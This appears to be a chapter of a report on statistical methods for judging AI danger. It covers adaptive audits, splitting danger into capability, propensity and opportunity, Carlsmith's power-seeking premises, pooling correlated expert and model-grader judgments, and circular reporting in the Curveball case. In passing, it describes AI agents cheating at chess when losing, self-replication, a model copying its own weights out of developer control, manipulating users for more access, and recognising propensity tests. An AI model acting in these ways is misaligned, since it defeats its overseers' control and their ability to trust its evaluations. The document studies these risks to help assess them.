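Testers often choose each new test case based on earlier results and stop when they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to give such audits a guaranteed error rate. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of all inputs and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold.

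One null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode, meaning no group of cases where its accuracy is below a threshold, say 90%. The auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a case from it at random, checks the system's answer and updates a running product of likelihood ratios. Suppose the auditor bets that accuracy in the group is only 70%. A wrong answer then multiplies the product by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3, and a right answer by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at most 1, whichever groups the auditor picks. If accuracy in the group is 70%, the product typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases.

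The other null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set number of cases. Rejecting this null means the system has passed the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully reject it before the auditor has gone through all of those cases. They also show that passing certifies the system as free of failure modes only if the auditor would eventually find any that exist, and only in the limit of a very large audit.

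Zhou and colleagues used a benchmark of science questions to simulate a system with a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could establish it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who adapted to earlier answers needed more cases, but did much better than those who followed a fixed plan. The fixed-plan audits often passed systems that had the weakness. Each pass was correct as a statement about the audit, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for evidence that the system had no weakness.

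A second experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those with low agreement. Both experiments measured ordinary accuracy, so they do not show how well such an auditor would find dangerous behaviour, which may be much rarer or hidden by the model.

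Bhardwaj and colleagues built a similar certificate for chains of agents, using an e-value that remains valid when people monitor a system continuously. In their tests, it wrongly rejected the null at most 4.7% of the time. They also measured the dependence that makes multiplication unsafe, in 18,000 trials where one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference.

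The correlation between the two copies' failures was 0.92. These were failures at a task rather than errors in judging danger, so the figure may not apply to evaluations. If two graders' errors were that strongly correlated, two positives in the running example would have a combined likelihood ratio of 8.5, barely more than the 8 for a single positive.

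## Danger as capability, propensity and opportunity together

The running example has so far treated each evaluation as a test of danger, but most real evaluations test only one part of it, such as capability, propensity or opportunity. A system with excellent hacking skills is not dangerous unless it also tends to misuse them and its deployment gives it the chance. A likelihood ratio for hacking skill therefore needs to be converted into one for danger before it is used.

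### The three parts

Suppose the specified harm is an AI system copying its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. The system has the capability if it can find and exploit a weakness in the developer's network. It has the propensity if it tends to do so when escape would help with some goal. It has the opportunity if, for example, it works as a programming agent on a network where it can reach the weights and nobody monitors it closely.

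Research often covers only one of these three components. *ANCHOR* (2026) cites a finding about capability, that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. *SysAdmin* (2026) cites an experiment on propensity, in which AI agents told to beat a chess engine cheated when they were losing. The paper distinguishes such misbehaviour in a controlled setting from loss of control, which also requires strong capabilities.

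Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues drew an influential early version of the distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons acquisition, and separately for the propensity to use capabilities harmfully. They expected propensity to be harder to test. If a model says it does not mind being shut down, for instance, that is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. They treated much of what this report calls opportunity as a limit on evaluation, because risk also depends on how a system interacts with the world.

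Later frameworks cover opportunity in more detail, often under the name "affordances". The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk, including access to tools and the level of human oversight. Its propensities include unreliability and a tendency to invent facts, so they are not limited to harmful goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the likelihood of losing control depends heavily on the deployment environment, including what the system is allowed to do and how critical the systems around it are.

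*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) takes its three factors from criminology: a misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The third factor treats part of opportunity as a skill of the model, so a single test of deception could be evidence about two factors.

Separating capability, propensity and opportunity also matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can rest on the absence of any one of the three, but outsiders cannot check them all equally well. An outsider with access to a model can test its capabilities, but needs the company's help to learn what the model can reach inside the company and who monitors it. For example, METR (2025) used unpublished documents and interviews with key employees to review Anthropic's report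 on sabotage risk.

### From a capability result to a probability of danger

Suppose a developer gives a system a 0.5 probability of having the capability, 0.1 of having the propensity and 0.5 of having the opportunity. If the three are independent:

$$P(D)=0.5\times0.1\times0.5=0.025$$

The system then tests positive on a capability evaluation with a likelihood ratio of 8. This result is evidence only about capability, so it raises the odds of capability from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89. The probability of danger rises from 2.5% to 0.89 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4.4%, and even certainty about the capability would raise it only to 5%. Applying the likelihood ratio directly to danger would incorrectly give 17%.

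Many systems that are not dangerous have the capability too, and they also test positive. Let L be the likelihood ratio for one part, and let q be the share of non-dangerous systems that have that part. If the result depends only on whether the system has the part, the ratio for danger is:

$$LR_{\text{danger}}=\frac{L}{1-q+qL},\qquad q=\frac{P(\text{part})-P(D)}{1-P(D)}$$

In the example, q is 0.475 / 0.975, or about 0.49, so a ratio of 8 for capability becomes a ratio of only 1.8 for danger. However large L is, the ratio for danger can't exceed 1/q, which is about 2.1.

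The same evaluation accuracy is worth more when it concerns the rarest part:

| Result | Ratio for the part | Ratio for danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, positive | 8 | 1.8 | 4.4% |
| Capability, certain | – | 2.1 | 5% |
| Propensity, positive | 8 | 5.2 | 11.8% |
| Propensity, certain | – | 13 | 25% |

Now suppose the system tests positive for all three parts, with a likelihood ratio of 8 for each test and independent errors. Multiplying the ratios gives 512, which would raise the probability of danger to 93%. Updating the probability of each part separately and multiplying the results gives 0.89 × 0.47 × 0.89, or 37%. The first figure is too high because multiplying the ratios treats evidence about three different hypotheses as evidence about one. Double counting isn't the cause, since the tests' errors are independent.

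Multiplying the converted ratios doesn't work either. Using 1.8 × 5.2 × 1.8 gives a probability of only 30%, which is too low because a non-dangerous system must lack at least one part, so three positives are rarer among such systems than independence would imply. The safe procedure is to update the probability of each part and then multiply those probabilities.

Shevlane and colleagues recommended a more cautious rule, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. If the developer sets propensity to 1 in the example, the probability of danger is 25% before the capability test and 44% after a positive result. The rule is a sensible way to decide which models need strong safeguards when nobody can measure propensity well, but 44% is not an estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous.

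### Ruling out one part

Danger requires capability, propensity and opportunity together, so a result that rules out any one of them rules out danger. A developer who could prove that a system lacked the capability would not need to know anything about its propensity. A clean result can therefore be much stronger evidence than a positive one, which can raise the probability of danger only as high as the probability that the other two parts are both present.

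Most clean results are too weak for this. With the running example's ratio of 0.22, a clean capability result lowers the probability of danger from 2.5% to 0.9%, and a clean propensity result lowers it to 0.6%. An audit with a sensitivity of 0.222, the average for the hardest models in AuditBench, would lower it only from 2.5% to 2.2%. A capability test alone would need a sensitivity of about 98%, at the same specificity, to bring the probability down to 0.1%.

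Opportunity is different because the developer partly decides it. Disconnecting a system from the internet can remove some routes to harm even if no one has tested the model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends asking, for each affordance, whether the system's task requires it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested giving a model more exposure to the world only as evidence of its safety accumulates. These restrictions protect only while they are in place, and a useful product usually needs some of the access that would make harm possible.

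### When the parts affect one another

The three parts are unlikely to be independent. The chain rule allows for this:

$$P(D)=P(C)\times P(P\mid C)\times P(O\mid C,P)$$

C, P and O stand for capability, propensity and opportunity. The second factor is the probability of propensity among systems that have the capability, which may differ from the average of 0.1 across all systems. Suppose it is 0.18 among capable systems and 0.02 among the others, and that 60% of systems with both capability and propensity have the opportunity. The probability of danger is then 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.6, or 5.4%, more than twice the original estimate. If developers instead watched their most capable systems so closely that only 20% of systems with both had the opportunity, the probability would be 1.8%. The three separate probabilities alone are consistent with any probability of danger from 0 to 10%.

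Capability could raise propensity because a system that plans further ahead may see more ways that breaking a rule would help with its task. It could also lower propensity if a more capable system understands its instructions better. Capability can affect opportunity too. The *Playbook* warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. Opportunity can also increase capability, since a model with internet access can do more than the same model without it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) concludes that a model with internet access needs different and probably stricter evaluations.

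Third, more capable models may be better at recognising propensity tests, which would make these tests less sensitive to the systems that matter most. Suppose a test detects the propensity in 80% of the less capable systems that have it but in only 30% of the capable ones, with a specificity of 0.9 for both. A system then tests positive for capability and negative for propensity. With the original independent probabilities for the three parts, a developer who assumed 80% sensitivity for all systems would put the probability of danger at 1.1%. The correct figure is 3.6%, which is higher than the 2.5% the developer started with.

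Every dangerous system is capable, so the share of dangerous systems that a test screens out depends only on its sensitivity to capable systems. A sensitivity measured on weak positive controls would therefore give false reassurance.

Some researchers doubt that this kind of calculation suits the problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes literature that argues classic probabilistic frameworks can't be applied to loss of control in complex systems that include AI. The chain rule is true of any clearly defined events, but it is harder to define those events and estimate their conditional probabilities when people, institutions and several AI systems keep reacting to one another.

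### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the whole world rather than one system. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

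| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
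| Some deployed systems seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that did not fit all six premises. He called the figures subjective and unstable. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

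Critics object that multiplying many probabilities tends to give too low an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses three ways it could happen.

People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, each of six premises independently comes true with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.3. Each premise has an average probability of 0.6, and multiplying six of these gives 4.7%. The correct probability that all six come true is 27%, because each premise that comes true makes the first kind of world more likely. By the sixth premise, the conditional probability has risen from 60% to 90%. Someone who kept using 60% would ignore the premises' common cause, just as a developer ignores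 one when multiplying likelihood ratios from tests with shared errors.

The number of premises can also affect the answer. Someone reluctant to give any premise more than 90% could not give the conclusion of a ten-premise argument more than 35%, however strong the case for it. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, developers might build power-seeking systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith accepts this point and treats the product of his premise probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophes of this kind.

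He replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. Evidence of bias in one method does not show that another is better, and some outcomes do require many conditions. He also thinks his premises capture most of the risk he has in mind, since he would be much less worried if one of them were false.

As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the longer version was unbiased. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, another researcher who worries about AI risk, wrote that 5% was much too low.

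The objection is a reason to check whether each probability takes the earlier premises into account. The same bias can also overstate danger. Someone who lists six conditions for a good outcome and gives each 80% without considering how they are related would, after multiplying them, find only a 26% chance of safety.

### When a person supplies the intent

Carlsmith left out harm that people cause by misusing AI. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon already has the intent, so the model doesn't need harmful goals. Misuse causes harm under a different combination of conditions: the model has the capability, someone with harmful intentions and the necessary resources tries to use it, and the model's refusals and other safeguards fail.

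The model's behaviour still matters. *ANCHOR* tests whether AI agents that can run commands on a computer will help malicious users produce harmful material, and Shevlane and colleagues say alignment evaluations should look for resistance to such users. Complete obedience would prevent some kinds of loss of control but makes misuse easier. A high score on a test that rewards following instructions could therefore suggest a lower risk of loss of control but a higher risk of misuse.

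*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes models in which harm can follow from either of several sets of conditions. Let M mean that a person with the intent and the resources tries to misuse the system, and F that the safeguards fail. The specified harm is then possible if:

$$C \text{ and } [(P \text{ and } O) \text{ or } (M \text{ and } F)]$$

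Suppose M has a probability of 0.2 and F of 0.5, independently of everything else. The probability of the misuse conjunction is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, compared with 2.5% for danger from the system's own propensity. The probability that at least one holds is 7.3%. Proof that the system has no harmful propensity would lower that probability to 5%. Proof that it lacks the capability would lower it to zero, and a positive capability result with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise it to 12.9%, because both conjunctions require capability.

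The probability of M depends on who can use the system. With millions of users, a developer can hardly assume that none of them intends harm, and the Code tells companies to consider the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. But Shevlane and colleagues point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause the extreme harm they want. The probability of F depends on how the developer releases the model, since people who have a copy of the weights may be able to train it further to remove its refusals.

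Some harms can occur without a malicious user or a harmful propensity in the model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* distinguishes active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. An operator who approves every action without reading it could let a system with no harmful propensity cause serious damage by mistake. Evaluating the model alone would reveal little about that risk, because it depends mainly on how people use the system.

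## Pooling the judgments of assessors who share information

Nobody has measured most of the probabilities needed to estimate danger, so developers and regulators often ask several experts for their judgments. Experts who agree may have found separate evidence or may all have read the same report, and the pooled probability depends heavily on which.

### Three assessors who each say 20%

Suppose three assessors start from a shared prior of 5%. Each then studies some evidence and puts the probability of danger at 20%. The prior odds are 1 to 19 and each assessor's posterior odds are 1 to 4, so the evidence that each one saw has an implied likelihood ratio of:

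$$\frac{1/4}{1/19}=4.75$$

If all three saw the same evidence, it justifies only one update, and the pooled answer is 20%. If their evidence is conditionally independent, the three ratios multiply:

$$\frac{1}{19}\times4.75^3=5.64$$

Odds of 5.64 to 1 are a probability of 85%.

Multiplying the assessors' odds instead of their likelihood ratios would give 1 to 64, or 1.5%. That is below the prior, although all three assessors found evidence of danger. The mistake is that each assessor's odds already include the prior, so the product includes it three times. For n assessors with odds $O_i$ and shared prior odds $O_0$, the correct formula counts it once:

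$$O=O_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{O_i}{O_0}=\frac{\prod_i O_i}{O_0^{\,n-1}}$$

Whoever pools the answers therefore needs to know the prior. If the three assessors had started from 10%, each implied ratio would be only 2.25, and pooling them as independent evidence would give 56%.

It is impossible to tell from the assessors' answers alone whether their evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Both should put the probability that it has two heads at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled answer is also 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5.

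### Four pooling rules

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of the log-odds. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$P=\sum_i w_ip_i \qquad\qquad \log O=\sum_i w_i\log O_i$$

A third rule multiplies the implied likelihood ratios, as above. Extremising starts from an average and pushes it further from 50%, for example by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1. The table applies these rules, with equal weights, to two panels that share a 5% prior:

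| Rule | Panel says 20%, 20%, 20% | Panel says 5%, 20%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 20% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 20% | 19% |
| Multiplying likelihood ratios | 85% | 83% |
| Extremising the log-odds by a factor of 2 | 5.9% | 5.3% |

Linear pooling, which averages the assessors' probabilities, is exact if one assessor has weighed all the available evidence correctly and each is equally likely to be the one who did. Otherwise the average tends to be under-confident. Satopää and colleagues cite a proof that averages lie too close to 50% even when every individual forecast is well calibrated.

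Linear pooling also gives different answers depending on whether the averaging happens before or after assessors update on new evidence. Suppose two assessors give probabilities of 1% and 50%, and both then learn of a result with a likelihood ratio of 8. Averaging first gives 73%, while updating first gives 48%. Logarithmic pooling gives 45% in either order. This method suits assessors who have read the same evidence and made small, unrelated mistakes in weighing it. However, a single assessor who answers 0% forces the pooled answer to 0%.

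Both averages also let uninformed assessors dilute the evidence. In the second panel, the assessor who says 5% has only repeated the prior. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it correctly has no effect when the ratios are multiplied, but it pulls both averages towards 5%. However, multiplication double counts any information the assessors share.

Extremising is meant to correct under-confident averages, but the usual version assumes a prior near 50%. For a rare danger, it can move the average in the wrong direction. The first panel's 20% is above the prior and is therefore evidence of danger, yet extremising lowers it to 5.9%.

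The remedy is to extremise the evidence instead of the probability, by multiplying the assessors' average log likelihood ratio by a factor a and adding the result to the prior log-odds. This is the same shrunken sum already used for tests, with a shrinkage factor of a/n, where n is the number of assessors.

For three assessors, a is 1 if they share all their evidence and 3 if their evidence is conditionally independent. If they share only some of it, a is the effective number of assessors, calculated the same way as for tests. If their evidence is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, a is 1.5 and the first panel's pooled probability is 35%.

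### Shared errors or separate evidence

Robert Winkler published a standard model of correlated expert errors in 1981. Each expert estimates the same unknown quantity θ, and the estimates $x_i$ equal θ plus errors that are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ. With little other information about θ, the best estimate and its variance are:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\mathbf 1^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x}{\mathbf 1^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}\qquad \text{Var}=\frac{1}{\mathbf 1^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

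Here **1** is a column of ones. The formula is a weighted average that gives less weight to experts with large errors or errors that others share. A weight can be negative. For example, if one expert's errors have twice the standard deviation of another's and the two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the better expert gets a weight of 1.33 and the worse one −0.33.

Suppose θ is the log-odds of danger that an ideal assessor would reach from the evidence. Then if three assessors all say 20%, the pooled estimate is also 20%, whatever the correlation between their errors. The correlation affects only the uncertainty around that estimate. If each assessor's error has a standard deviation of 1 in natural log-odds, the 95% interval is 7% to 44% when the errors are independent and 5% to 55% when their correlation is 0.5.

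Satopää and colleagues doubt that forecasters all try to measure one true probability and differ only through mistakes. In their partial-information model, forecasters differ because they have seen different evidence. The model has a pool of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if their sum exceeds a threshold t. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool, and any two have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. If $X_i$ is the sum of the evidence that forecaster i saw, the pooled probability is:

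$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{\dfrac{\sum_i X_i}{1+(n-1)\lambda}-t}{\sqrt{1-\dfrac{n\delta}{1+(n-1)\lambda}}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Satopää and colleagues set the threshold t to 0, which gives a prior of 50%. Setting it to 1.645 gives the 5% prior used here. If each assessor sees a fifth of the pool of evidence and gives a probability of 20%, the pooled probability is 20% when they share all their evidence, 36% when they share half and 95% when they share none. The last figure is higher than the 85% from multiplication because separate pieces of evidence in this model are independent across all systems, rather than within the dangerous and harmless groups.

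Winkler's model and the partial-information model therefore give different answers when every assessor says 20%. To choose between them, an organiser has to consider why the assessors might have differed. Winkler's model fits better if they all read the same test transcripts but judged them differently, while the partial-information model fits better if one examined the transcripts, another the training data and a third the AI's internal activity.

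Satopää and colleagues tested their model on 44 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in a tournament on world events. These forecasters answered 123 questions, and 23 of the events happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Giving every event the overall frequency | 0.152 |
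| Average probability | 0.132 |
| Average log-odds | 0.128 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

The improvement over the average log-odds is small, and Satopää and colleagues present the test as a simple demonstration. Their method estimates δ and λ from the forecasts alone, by treating forecasts far from 50% as well informed and similar forecasts as based on overlapping information. For a rare danger, the method would therefore treat assessors as well informed even if they had no evidence and all repeated a 5% prior.

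### Asking assessors to predict one another

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll estimate the effect of overlapping information by asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the others' average. People who know that some of their evidence is private should expect the others' estimates to stay closer to the shared evidence.

Suppose everyone sees shared evidence that points to s, and each person also has private evidence, which averages out to the true value θ across a large crowd. If people give their private evidence a weight of w, the average estimate is:

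$$\bar f=(1-w)s+w\theta$$

Nobody knows the others' private evidence, so each person's best guess is that it will match their own estimate. The average prediction of the others' answers is then:

$$\bar g=(1-w)s+w\bar f$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\bar f-\bar g=w(\theta-\bar f)$, so the true value is $\bar f+(\bar f-\bar g)/w$.

For example, suppose a coin has a 70% chance of heads. The shared flips suggest 50%, and people give private and shared flips equal weight. Their average estimate is 60%, and on average they predict that the others' estimates will average 55%. Dividing this 5-point gap by 0.5, the weight on private flips, gives a correction of 10 points. Adding it to the average estimate gives the right answer of 70%.

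The organiser usually doesn't know w. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" adds the gap once, which gives 65% in the example. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds it twice and proves that this is the largest correction of its kind that never has a greater expected squared error than the simple average, given a large crowd and ideal answers. He compared the methods on existing data, including Palley and Soll's experiments with biased coins. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error in each:

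| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 points | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have private flips | 12.8 points | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some people share the same extra flips | 9.3 points | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 calories | 399 | 382 |

Rilling's method beat the simple average in all twelve experiments, although the difference was not statistically significant in two of them. Among the coin tasks, the gains were smallest when the better-informed people all had the same extra evidence, as experts who have read the same confidential report probably would.

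The method is less suitable for rare dangers. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most for coins whose true chance of heads was near 50% and least for those near 0% or 100%, because people's answers to both questions drifted towards 50%. Pivoting can also give impossible probabilities. If assessors say 3% on average and expect the others to say 8%, the minimal pivot gives −2%. With only three assessors, their private evidence may not average out. Still, the second question takes little time, and an organiser could tell from the gap between the two answers whether assessors think they know something the others don't.

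### Panels on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

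Experts estimated the probability of a much larger catastrophe by 2100, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The experts and superforecasters roughly agree about the smaller event, but how much their agreement should raise an estimate depends on the prior and evidence they share. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups started from the public's 35%. If they saw the same evidence, averaging their log-odds would give 66%. If their evidence were conditionally independent, multiplying the likelihood ratios would give 88%, or 79% if both had started from a prior of 50%.

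No published study seems to have measured how much the panel members' reading or social circles overlap, but there are signs that both do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's superforecasters qualified through the tournament that Satopää and colleagues studied. The best forecasters in that tournament worked in teams, and their teams' average forecasts often needed little or no extremising, which Satopää and colleagues attribute to shared information.

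The panel's written explanations also suggest that its members drew on the same public information. The institute asked them when a major government would restrict an AI release. Those who expected it early cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected it late argued that such voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary. If forecasters reach different answers by interpreting the same public facts differently, averaging their judgments is more suitable than multiplying them.

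Groups can agree closely because they started from the same information. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, all three groups predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. All three could start from the same published figure of 1.5 hours, so their agreement provides little more evidence than one careful extrapolation would.

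Besides spreading evidence, social ties can lead people to hold back what they know in order to fit in. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes a 2011 experiment in which groups answered general-knowledge questions less accurately when members could see other people's estimates, yet felt more confident. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports a similar result from Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Forecasts were better when users could not see others' estimates first, and Estimize changed its platform accordingly.

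Some panels share information on purpose. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an AI-risk panel whose members gave anonymous ratings over three rounds in late 2025 and saw their peers' reasoning before revising. Sharing reasoning can improve each person's judgment, but it makes the final answers less independent. An organiser who keeps the first-round answers, along with each person's prior and main sources, can still see what each member knew independently.

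### Panels of language models

Language models that grade transcripts are also assessors, and their judgments may not be independent even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. When two of 71 models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

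In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. Better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were correlated.

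Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer to questions that people often dispute. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar dependence on a different task, in which models judge which of two answers is better. The table shows their results for 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
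|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row come from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If three assessors with a correlation of 0.56 each gave a probability of 20%, the normal formula would give a pooled probability of 32%, instead of the 85% that results from treating them as independent.

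Adding weak judges made the errors less correlated, but the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models. The effective number of judges measures how independent they are, and a majority vote gives an inaccurate independent judge the same weight as an accurate one. These studies measured errors on ordinary questions, so graders looking for dangerous behaviour could share more or fewer errors.

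### Theorems about AI advisers and how people use them

Disagreement on a panel can also mislead, because a panel can be visibly split even when its majority is almost certainly right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, study independent advisers who are each right with the same probability, and define visible dissent as at least two votes on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but users will see visible dissent 61% of the time. They prove that as the panel grows, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, but never does if each is right at least 80% of the time.

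A split vote is still evidence. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6, compared with 94% overall.

In simulations with correlated advisers, Sasahara and colleagues found fewer split panels and more that were unanimously wrong. Unusually frequent agreement can therefore be a warning sign of shared errors. Kohli's nine judges were all correct on 29% of questions, while independent judges with the same accuracy would all be correct on about 3%. Easy questions explain some of this difference, so a developer should allow for difficulty before attributing agreement to shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues leave the question of how people respond to splits to future experiments.

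Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who combines their own evidence with an AI adviser's. They prove that advice can make the person less accurate if they fully trust a weak adviser, already have more than half of its evidence and treat all of it as new. Suppose the person is right 76% of the time, the adviser is right 67% of the time, and the person already has 90% of the adviser's evidence. By the model's formula, treating all of the advice as new would lower the person's accuracy to 75%. The loss is small because accuracy here depends only on which side of 50% the person's estimate falls.

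Kong and colleagues then analyzed data from 315 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, though they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People advised by GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone. The data also ruled out the theorem's assumption that people completely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. But the data could not show how well people allow for that overlap, because they already had only about 7% to 13% of the AI's evidence.

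An expert who reads the same transcripts as an AI grader would share far more evidence with it than that. The expert should record a judgment before seeing the grader's, and whoever pools the two should treat the grader's judgment mainly as a check on the expert's reading.

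## Repeated reports from a single source

Circular reporting happens when information from one source reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like confirmation. An exact copy of a report would arrive whether or not the claim in it is true, so its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1. An analyst who doesn't know it is a copy may count it as independent evidence. US intelligence agencies relied on circular reporting in two cases before the 2003 Iraq war.

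### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Their judgment, in a joint assessment for senior officials called a National Intelligence Estimate, depended largely on a claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories. They attributed this claim to "multiple sensitive sources", but nearly all the detail came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the Pentagon, which distributed almost 100 reports from him.

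Several things seemed to support his account:

| Apparent support | What it was |
|---|---|
| Almost 100 reports | One man's account |
| Several countries' services judged it credible in 2001 | Different readers of the same account |
| Satellite images of buildings he had described | Evidence that he knew the sites, but not that Iraq made weapons there |
| A report from an Iraqi exile group's informant | The word of a man the CIA had judged a fabricator by May 2002 |
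| Two trailers found in 2003, with parts Curveball recognised in photographs | Almost certainly equipment for making hydrogen |

The trailers were circular evidence in another way, because officials relied on Curveball's account to identify them, and they were then supposed to confirm that account. Two other informants, apparently separate from Curveball, had each supplied one report about mobile facilities, but one later withdrew his claim.

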